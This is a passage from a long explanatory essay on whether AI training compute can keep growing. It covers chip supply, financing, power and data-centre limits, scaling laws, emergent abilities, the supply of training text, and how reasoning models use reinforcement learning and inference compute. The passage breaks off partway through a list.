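Epoch's central estimate is that training runs will reach the limit on their length in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. They may already have stopped getting longer, since *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier runs had settled at around two months. Without longer runs, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5, unless developers added chips faster. To keep the old pace, they would have to increase their number of chips about 3.5-fold each year instead of 2.5-fold.

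### When one run outgrows the supply

If the compute used in the largest training run grows 5 times a year and the supply of chips grows 2.5 times, the run's share of the supply doubles every year. *AI in 2030* estimated that a frontier run in 2025 occupied about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it was under way. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 40% in 2029 and 80% in 2030, and in 2031 the run would need more than the whole world's capacity.

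This result depends heavily on the two rates. The 2.5 figure is for quarterly sales, but the total stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. As long as some of the growth comes from longer runs, the capacity in use at any one moment grows by only about 3.6 times a year. The table shows how much of the world's capacity one run would occupy in 2029 under each combination of rates.

| Growth in the capacity one run occupies | World capacity grows 2.5× a year | World capacity grows 3× a year |
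|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 40% | 19% |
| 3.6× a year | 11% | 5% |

In every case the share rises, so the two trends can't both continue forever. At least one will have to change, which could happen in 2030 or well into the following decade.

Growth in supply may also slow further. Sales of AI compute grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, before growth settled at the current rate. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported signs of another slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may have reflected buyers moving between two generations of Nvidia chips.

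Any one company will run short of computing power before the world does. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 2.2 million. The central estimates for the five developers with the most compute add up to about 6 million, out of roughly 16 million in operation worldwide. The rest served smaller developers and other uses, such as choosing which posts and ads people see.

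Leading developers have therefore been able to grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025. In an illustration by Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry built new capacity. Keeping up fourfold growth would then mean more than doubling the world's spending on AI data centers every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

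### Training, experiments and serving users

Developers can also enlarge a training run by taking compute from their other work, which uses most of the total. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs for released models, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The rest paid for experiments, basic research, unreleased models and generating training data. The final runs' share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

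Serving users takes much of what remains. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. By 2025, OpenAI was splitting its compute about evenly between inference and research, including training. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025.

*AI in 2030* gives an economic reason for the roughly even split of compute between training and inference. Within limits, a developer can get answers of the same quality by training a better model or by letting a weaker one run longer, and a tenfold increase in either training or inference compute replaces about a tenfold increase in the other. A company that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference could therefore get the same results by using 10 on each, which would reduce its total from 101 units to 20. This is why Epoch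 expects training and inference compute to grow together, even though reasoning models use far more compute per answer.

On the 2024 figures, OpenAI's final training runs took about a fourteenth of its total spending on compute. In principle, it could have made them 14 times larger without renting more chips, but only by ending its experiments and shutting down ChatGPT. Cutting back on experiments would also make it harder to find better methods. Meanwhile, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), users' demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year in mid-2026, while the number that the world's chips could produce was growing three- or fourfold.

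### The case for growth to 2030

*AI in 2030* predicts that the largest models of 2030 will take about 10²⁹ FLOP to train, roughly 1,000 times as much as the leading models of 2025. That is 200 times as much as Grok 4, which used more compute than most of its rivals. Epoch argues that training compute has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010, and that extending the trend in 2020 would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 fairly accurately. It looked for an obstacle that would clearly break the trend before 2030 and found none, though it considered investment the largest uncertainty.

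At 30% of top speed, 15 million H100s, equivalent to nearly all the AI compute operating at the end of 2025, would take about eight and a half months to perform the 10²⁹ operations in such a run. To finish in two months, a developer would need more than 60 million. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.5-fold each year, that would be about a tenth of the capacity available at the end of 2029, so the supply of chips does not rule out the prediction.

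The trend's long history is weaker evidence of continued growth than it appears, because most of the past growth happened when compute was easy to get. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* makes this argument against the group's own forecast. For years a developer could rent chips from a cloud company with almost no wait. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year, and a data center that costs a few billion takes one or two years. At $300 billion, the industry would need new chip factories, which take four or five years. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between the decision to invest and the finished model. Investors who want to see a return before they commit more money will have to wait longer each time. On this reasoning, a company's stock of compute would reach $1 trillion around 2035, rather than around 2030 as on the earlier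 trend, and forecasts of capability that assume steady growth would be too early.

The leading companies' spending on compute does not yet show the slowdown. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

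### Money

The largest cloud and internet companies were on course to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even this would not meet demand. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth depends more on borrowing.

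So far lenders have been willing to fund computing power for AI. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building program that Anthropic announced when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Most of the money, $34.5 billion, buys chips that Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which profits from the chips, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders charged 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt and 8.5% on the unprotected part, which also ranks last for repayment. Epoch concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers.

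The Information took the opposite view, calling capital the primary bottleneck when it introduced a panel of executives from three smaller cloud companies. Both views may be right, but for different borrowers. Lenders gave Anthropic good terms because richer companies shared the risk, and a small cloud company may have no such backer.

Over a longer period, training costs become hard to sustain without far larger revenues. Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train. If that cost grew 3.5-fold each year, a comparable run in 2029 would cost about $75 billion. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't support the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, repeating this decade's increase in training compute would take until about 2050. Revenue has grown quickly enough that the optimistic case remains possible. Anthropic's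 annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026.

### Memory, power and building time

An AI chip needs fast memory beside its processor, or the processor sits idle waiting for data. In 2025, shortages of this high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, held back AI chip production, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The supply of processors did not limit production. Memory now accounts for 63% of an AI chip's component costs, up from 52% in early 2024.

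Manufacturers are still managing to expand production. Shipments of Google's chips, which Broadcom supplies, doubled in a single quarter of 2026 to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. Counting FLOP can also understate the improvement. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, a measure that accounts for memory and the connections between chips, grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6 times.

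Electricity is a more visible constraint. A data center that draws one gigawatt uses as much power as about a million American homes and costs around $38 billion to build and equip. *AI in 2030* estimates that the largest training run of 2030 would need about 10 gigawatts, more than almost any power plant produces. The record for a single site was around 1 gigawatt in 2026 and has been doubling every ten months. At that pace, it would reach 10 gigawatts in 2029. Developers can also split a run across several sites, as Google did for one of its Gemini models, and add solar panels with batteries or gas turbines that bypass the grid.

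Gigawatt sites take about two years to build, so satellite images and permits give some idea of what will exist in 2028. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would grow from 1.5 million H100s in November 2026 to about 6 million in January 2028. But the largest site on Epoch's list for that date, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, should have 3.7 million. This suggests that capacity will keep growing, but somewhat more slowly, although companies may build faster than planned or have projects that Epoch hasn't found.

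### Local opposition and export rules

In November 2026, US voters opposed data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across 10 states, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents object to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution. A developer that loses one site can look for another, but land with permits and a large power connection is scarce. Such votes are therefore more likely to delay data center construction and raise its cost than to stop it, unless states or the federal government adopt similar restrictions.

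Export rules mainly affect who gets the chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese companies had got around this by renting chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster wrote that month. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects that losing all access to rented chips abroad would double the time between its major models to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times.

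China's own hardware is far from filling the gap. Epoch AI estimates that a data center in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei chips has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Smuggled chips add an unknown amount of computing power. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a difference that Epoch considers consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

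## How training compute improves a model

The second premise is that more compute makes models more capable. Researchers can predict quite precisely how compute reduces a model's errors in predicting text, but they know much less about how those errors relate to how well the model does the tasks people want done.

Researchers measure a model's prediction error with a number called *loss*. At each point in a passage, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, 1% gives 4.6, and 100% gives zero. The model's loss is the average over many tokens, usually from text it did not see in training.

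### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell along smooth curves. With compute divided well between model size and data, loss was proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is training compute. Doubling the compute cut loss by about 3%, and a tenfold increase cut it by 11%. Some of these trends held over more than a ten-million-fold range. The number and width of the layers hardly mattered. Developers can use fitted formulas like this, called scaling laws, to estimate from small training runs how a larger one will perform.

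The approximation that training compute is 6 × *N* × *D* also comes from Kaplan and colleagues. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer has to choose between a larger model (*N*) and more text (*D*). Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute for a larger model. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, and most of the largest models of the next two years were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

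Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on should grow equally, each by about 3.2 times for a tenfold increase in compute. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher.

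Part of the disagreement came from how Kaplan and colleagues trained their models. Developers usually adjust the parameters by smaller and smaller amounts as a run nears its end. Kaplan's team used the same schedule of adjustments for every run, so a model measured partway through looked worse than it would have if the run had been planned to stop there. Most of their models were also very small, and small models are hard to train well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found no scaling law among small models when they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, but they found an accurate one when they tried 256. The law therefore describes what compute can achieve in a well-tuned run.

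### What ten times the compute does to loss

Hoffmann and colleagues proposed this formula:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect predictor cannot know which word follows "My sister's name is". The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. If only one of *N* and *D* grows, the term for the other stays the same and the improvement gradually stops.

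The first published values for this formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from a chart in the original paper and found that the published curve did not fit them. The software that fitted the curve had stopped too early, and rounding made the error worse. The published values implied that a model should see about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had seen 20. The corrected fit agrees with the figure of 20:

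*L* = 1.82 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2,085/*D*^0.366

The table applies it to Chinchilla and to three larger models. Each larger model has ten times the compute of the one before, divided equally between model size and training text.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.97 | 0.157 |
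| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.92 | 0.104 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.89 | 0.069 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.86 | 0.046 |

The first tenfold increase in training compute lowers loss by only 0.05, or less than 3%. The geometric average of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. Each further tenfold increase removes about a third of the loss that remains above the floor, so the absolute gains keep shrinking. Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives a larger fall of 11% because it has no floor. They knew that loss would eventually have to level off, but their models were too small to show it.

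At the recent growth rate of five times a year, each row takes about 17 months to reach from the one before, and the last row is close to the estimated compute of Grok 4. The last row is also a long extrapolation, since the largest models in the original experiments had about 16 billion parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of the floor at 0.03, which is not much smaller than the 0.046 that remains in the last row, so we can't tell from this formula how much room for improvement is left.

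In early 2025, many people concluded that this kind of scaling had stopped producing worthwhile gains. The release of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's attempt at a much larger model, was widely seen as a disappointment, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Later that year, GPT-5 outperformed it on tasks such as coding and search despite a smaller training run, according to Epoch AI. Both results are consistent with the scaling laws, which predict only a small fall in loss for a large increase in compute and do not cover the later stages of training that gave GPT-5 its advantage.

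### Why lower loss does not identify new abilities

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with any particular task. The fall of 0.05 in the example could mean that the model got slightly better at predicting every token, or that it got far better at 1% of tokens and no better at the rest. In the second case, the probability of the right answer on that 1% would rise from 0.4% to about 80%. If those tokens were the results of calculations, the model would have learned arithmetic, but its average loss would be the same as if it had improved slightly on everything. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives this averaging as one reason why loss is a poor predictor of scores on individual tasks.

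Loss is still a good guide to ability among models trained on the same text. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, rely on earlier experiments in which models with the same training data and equal loss had equal abilities, even if they differed in size or design. The relation weakens when the data change. When they compared models trained on two collections of web text, which collection seemed better on a test of conversational questions depended on whether they measured loss on ordinary web pages or on computer code.

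### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The distinction between loss and ability matters more because some abilities do not seem to improve as smoothly as loss does. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of apparent cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

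GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and similar sums until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, but models trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better. Writing out intermediate steps is important for problem-solving, but asking models to do this improved their answers to math word problems only when they had been trained with more than about 10²³ FLOP.

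Another case involved deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model failed, and its developers suspected that the model's design was unsuitable. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and used about eight times as much compute, did better than chance. So a flat score does not prove that a method has reached its limit, but more compute may still not help.

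Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model independently gets each one right with probability *p*, and it receives credit only if all ten are right. Its chance of receiving credit is then *p*¹⁰. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 lifts that chance from 0.1% to 11%. A further increase to 0.95, half as large, lifts it to 60%. On a test with 100 such tasks, the model with *p* = 0.5 would probably score zero and appear to have no ability.

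Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on arithmetic with GPT-3 models. When they gave partial credit for each correct digit, scores for the same answers rose steadily with model size. With all-or-nothing scoring but many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. Of the emergent abilities that others had reported in a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. The researchers also made image-processing networks appear to jump in ability by choosing a strict enough score.

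Wei and colleagues had already noted that loss on several emergent tasks improved while the score stayed flat. But they doubted that scoring fully explained the jumps, since jumps also appeared on tasks with a single multiple-choice answer.

Later work partly supports both sides. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on MMLU by the probability they gave to the correct answer, a measure that can rise gradually. Performance still stayed flat until loss fell below a threshold, then began to climb. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition that differed only in the random choices made during training. Even with a continuous measure of error, the results fell into two clusters, as if some models had learned the method and others had not. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*,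 concludes that the choice of scoring method explains some of the reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes inside models during single training runs.

These findings are compatible with a smooth overall curve. If a model learns thousands of small skills, each fairly abruptly but at different times, its average loss will still fall smoothly.

For employers, a jump caused by scoring can matter as much as any other. A tax return with nine correct steps out of ten is still wrong, so a model may be of little use for preparing returns at *p* = 0.8 and worth using, with some checking, at *p* = 0.95. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation makes such a change easier to foresee, because a forecaster can measure the success rate of individual steps long before the model can complete whole tasks. The calculation is only approximate, because errors in real work are not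 independent and a model that checks its work can repair some of them.

### Predicting test scores from compute

The simplest way to forecast a benchmark score is to relate it directly to training compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this at Apple with 130 experiments and 12 benchmarks. If *Q* is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing where the questions are multiple choice, they found that

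−log *Q* = *A*/*C*^α

with different values of *A* and α for each benchmark. The formula produces an S-shaped curve. Suppose, for illustration, that ten times the compute halves the left-hand side, which is the same as taking the square root of *Q*. A model that starts at 10% then goes to 32%, 56%, 75% and 87% with successive tenfold increases. The gains grow at first and then shrink, although the formula never changes.

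Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to their smaller runs and used it to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. On average the predictions were off by 2 percentage points. The largest error, 5.6 points, was on grade-school math problems. Predicting loss first and then converting it to a score worked less well, because errors from the two steps added up.

This is a good result, but it covers only a small increase in compute. A factor of 6.7 is a little over a year of growth in frontier training compute, and the largest of these runs used roughly a ten-thousandth of the compute of Grok 4. The fits also excluded models that scored less than 5 points above chance, so they apply to tasks on which models had already begun to improve.

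Forecasts are much less reliable across a wider set of tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalyzed 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. As models got better at predicting text, scores on the other 28 jumped, declined, rose and then fell, or showed no clear trend. Some of this irregularity came from the design of the experiments. One test of common sense had an irregular curve in one study and a smooth one in another, which used a different number of answer choices. Another test seemed to show no trend because the models were too similar to one another. More careful measurement would probably make some of the irregular tasks predictable.

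*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes a more flexible method, a neural network that learned to extrapolate scores from the records of earlier training runs. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped formula. A developer can use such a tool to plan a training run, but we learn less from it about why one task improves steadily and another does not.

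In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high a model can score after further training, given the compute used to train it to predict text. They gathered results for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks and drew a curve that about 98% of the models fell below. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve was at 83% for following precise instructions and 54% for hard competition mathematics.

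Zhang and colleagues then checked whether a curve fitted to one group of models also described models released in the following months. It did so closely for four of the six benchmarks, which cover science questions, professional knowledge and some kinds of reasoning. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve at the same compute, so better methods must account for much of the progress. The check covered only amounts of compute that both groups had in common, so it shows that the relation was stable over time but not that it extends to much larger models.

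Neither approach can be used to predict when a task that no model can do will become possible. In its 2025 forecast, Epoch AI argued that performance tends to improve predictably once a task begins to respond to scaling, so it treated its projections as a minimum. It gave proving a substantial new theorem without human help as an example of a task that had shown little progress. Little more than a year later, AI has proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades, which a forecaster who extrapolated only from existing scores would not have predicted.

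### When developers run out of text

The formula assumes that the amount of training text grows along with the model. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that on current trends developers would be using all of it between 2026 and 2032.

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a rough estimate of when training could use up the supply of text. A model trained on the full 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters and take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train, 54 times the compute of Grok 4. If training compute grows fivefold per year, models will reach that level around the beginning of 2028. Epoch AI expects the largest models of 2030 to use 10²⁹ FLOP, which would require about 580 trillion tokens, nearly twice the supply. Developers may reach the limit sooner, because they often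 reduce running costs by training small models on far more text than the rule suggests.

People are not writing new text fast enough to keep up with the growth in training compute. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year the amount of web text grows about 3%, while the compute spent on learning from text grows fourfold. Developers can train a model on the same text several times, but it learns less from each repetition. Eventually it starts to memorize passages, and its predictions of new text get worse. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, points out that the Chinchilla formula cannot represent this, because it does not distinguish between new and repeated tokens.

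Kim and colleagues looked for better ways to train models on only 200 million tokens of text, with no limit on compute. With standard methods, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then greatly strengthened a common technique that discourages memorizing by keeping parameter values small, and larger models again did better than smaller ones. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models improved results further. They estimated that standard methods would need about five times as much text to match the two techniques combined.

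If that gain held at full scale, it would allow about two more years of growth, because the compute that a supply of text can support rises with the square of the supply. But the experiments used only one seven-thousandth as much text as Chinchilla was trained on, and the estimate assumes unlimited compute.

Developers can also have models write new training text. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) warns that such text could make later models less accurate and more repetitive. The risk is smaller when a program can check the text and discard errors, as with code that has to pass tests or mathematics with known answers. Epoch AI expects such text to let training compute keep growing even if the supply of human writing grows slowly. That would give tasks with checkable results another advantage.

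### Whether predicting text teaches more than recall

A more basic objection is that a model trained to predict text learns to repeat what people have written, and that recall is not problem-solving. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a version of this argument by Lu and colleagues. They concluded that supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the model's instructions).

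The objection partly applies to the early evidence. Many of the tests that Wei and colleagues collected gave the model a few solved examples before the question. A model could succeed by copying the method in those examples, so its success is weak evidence that it can work out the steps itself. More parameters also let a model store more facts, and a higher score on a knowledge test may reflect only that.

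But a model can't predict all text well by recall alone. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than there are tokens in all human writing, so a model that reliably predicts their sums must have learned some procedure for adding. Addition is a routine task, though, and a model that can do it can't necessarily solve unfamiliar problems.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the objection is strongest for hard mathematics and following instructions. They compared the scores of models trained only to predict text with the best scores reached after further training. The text-prediction models scored well below the best in both areas, but close to it on professional knowledge. Compute used only for text prediction thus seems to produce knowledge more readily than problem-solving, and much of the difference in mathematics comes from what developers do with the model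 afterward.

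## Reasoning models, and how much of recent progress compute explains

Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, to make reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released its first, o1-preview, in September 2024, and DeepSeek, Anthropic and others soon followed. Reasoning models use extra compute to practice on problems during training and to work through each answer, so counting only the compute used to train models to predict text leaves out part of what compute contributes.

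### How rewarding correct answers produces reasoning

DeepSeek published an unusually open account of how it trained its R1 model, which Epoch AI summarized in early 2025. The developer starts with a model that already predicts text well and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The model receives a problem, such as a math question or a programming job with automatic tests.
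2. It writes several attempts. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. The program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less probable.

In a common version of the last step, the direction and strength of the adjustment depend on

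*r* − *r̄*

where *r* is an attempt's reward and *r̄* is the average reward of all the attempts at that problem. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25. The two right attempts then get a weight of +0.75 and the six wrong ones a weight of −0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight succeed.

The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. If the success rate is 1%, a batch of eight attempts has an 8% chance of containing a right answer, and a batch of 64 has a 47% chance. Training on text gives the model enough knowledge to reach some right answers, so reinforcement learning builds on text prediction.

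R1's reward depended only on the final answer. But attempts in which the model checks its work or abandons a bad approach tend to succeed more often, so training makes those habits more common. R1 learned to write long chains of reasoning this way, and its answers improved as the chains grew. Earlier models such as the original GPT-4 gained much less from being told to think longer.

In text prediction, a model gets a correction at every token. In reinforcement learning, an attempt of 10,000 tokens gets a single "right" or "wrong", which can reward a lucky guess. Reinforcement learning was still relatively cheap at first. Erdil estimated that DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on it for R1, when leading developers often spent tens of millions on training a model to predict text. Developers can also reuse the correct solutions as training text for later models.

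Some tasks provide few training rewards because attempts are slow or hard to check. A robot arm may need several minutes for each attempt at loading a dishwasher, and someone has to watch a video to judge its editing. Epoch AI therefore expected reasoning models to become superhuman first at tasks with answers that are easy to check. It gave a 3 in 5 chance that AI would prove arbitrary theorems better than top mathematicians by the end of 2027, and expected agents that reliably operate ordinary computer software to arrive significantly later. AI's progress in mathematics has been at least as fast as that forecast implied. Epoch also thought another model might judge work whose quality people easily recognize, such as legal writing. This would extend training to more tasks, but only those the model can judge reliably.

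### What more practice and longer answers buy

When a model writes out its reasoning, each new token can build on the results of earlier ones. This lets the model do calculations over thousands of passes that would be too long for one. The developer can use the extra compute for one long chain of reasoning or for many separate attempts, though separate attempts are useful only if there is a way to pick the best one.

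In October 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared the gains from longer answers with those from more reinforcement learning. He used charts that OpenAI had published for o1. The axes had no numbers, but the charts appeared to cover a hundredfold range of compute. On AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, giving the model 100 times as much compute per answer raised its score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take a 10,000-fold increase. A later OpenAI chart showed a similar slope, with a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold range.

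Scaling up reinforcement learning nevertheless seemed to take little compute, because developers started from such a small amount. The table uses Ord's illustration, in which reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the compute used for text prediction. Each row would bring roughly the same benefit as the one before.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to text prediction | Total training compute | Increase over the row above |
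|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.10 | 9% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 82% |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 450% |

A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached the third row. Ord concluded that cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over and that developers would have to rely on longer answers. Longer answers cost more every time someone uses the model, whereas a training run is a one-off expense. He also thought a longer answer gives a model more time without making it more intelligent.

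How bad this is for the argument from compute depends on how much inference compute it takes to replace training compute. Ord used earlier estimates that 1,000 times the inference compute replaces 100 times the training compute. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, he calculated that matching one jump between generations of GPT models would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's later forecast used a roughly one-for-one trade-off between training and inference, which would reduce the million to 10,000. That is still far too expensive for a developer already at the third row. Ord's conclusion about the near future therefore holds on either figure, provided the methods stay the same.

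Epoch AI had responded in an early 2025 article to a related argument of Ord's, that compute would shift from training models to serving users and so disrupt AI companies' business model. It noted that developers can run a reasoning model internally, keep the correct solutions and train the next model on them, so longer thinking can improve future models as well as current answers. Epoch expected compute to stay roughly balanced between training and serving users, as it had after earlier inventions that let developers use more compute for one and less for the other, but called this a guess.

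The high cost of longer answers also need not last. Epoch AI estimated that prices fall 13-fold a year, and at that rate an answer that costs 100 times too much today would reach an acceptable price in about 1.8 years. Better training methods can likewise get more progress from the same compute in reinforcement learning. Ord's slopes come from a few OpenAI models and mostly from one kind of mathematics exam, and they do not show how fast the methods will improve.

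### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tests longer thinking much more broadly, with up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Most of the researchers were at the UK AI Security Institute. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt. When a model's working text grew too long, it wrote a summary and continued from that. It could also submit up to 999 answers, and in half of the attempts it was told whether each answer was right.

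The table compares these budgets with the largest that evaluators typically use. Its last column shows the average gain for each tenfold increase in the budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
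| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Even the best of these returns is well below the 30 points per tenfold increase that Ord read from the AIME chart. The returns also vary widely between tasks. A budget 600 times larger barely improved results on medical conversations, where all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. On hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The mathematics result is rough because it comes from only 12 FrontierMath problems and the gain differed greatly between models.

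Part of the benefit of further submissions came from being told which answers were wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 when it wasn't. The advantage of feedback was smaller in software engineering, 16 points against 13, and not statistically significant on the other three benchmarks. A company can provide such feedback when its software has good tests, but usually can't when the task is to answer an unhappy customer.

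McFadyen and colleagues also counted a task as solved if any submission was right, even when the model had no way to identify it. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, especially on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. For tasks without a checker, the published curves are therefore closer to what a model can produce than to what a user would receive.

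Newer models made better use of large inference budgets, solving harder tasks more consistently, while the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets on FrontierMath. Training and thinking time thus reinforce each other, and comparing two models at a single small budget can understate the progress between them. Giving the newer model a larger budget overstates the progress, because some of the apparent gain comes from the extra inference compute.

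### Whether reasoning models made progress faster

Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It used four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks;
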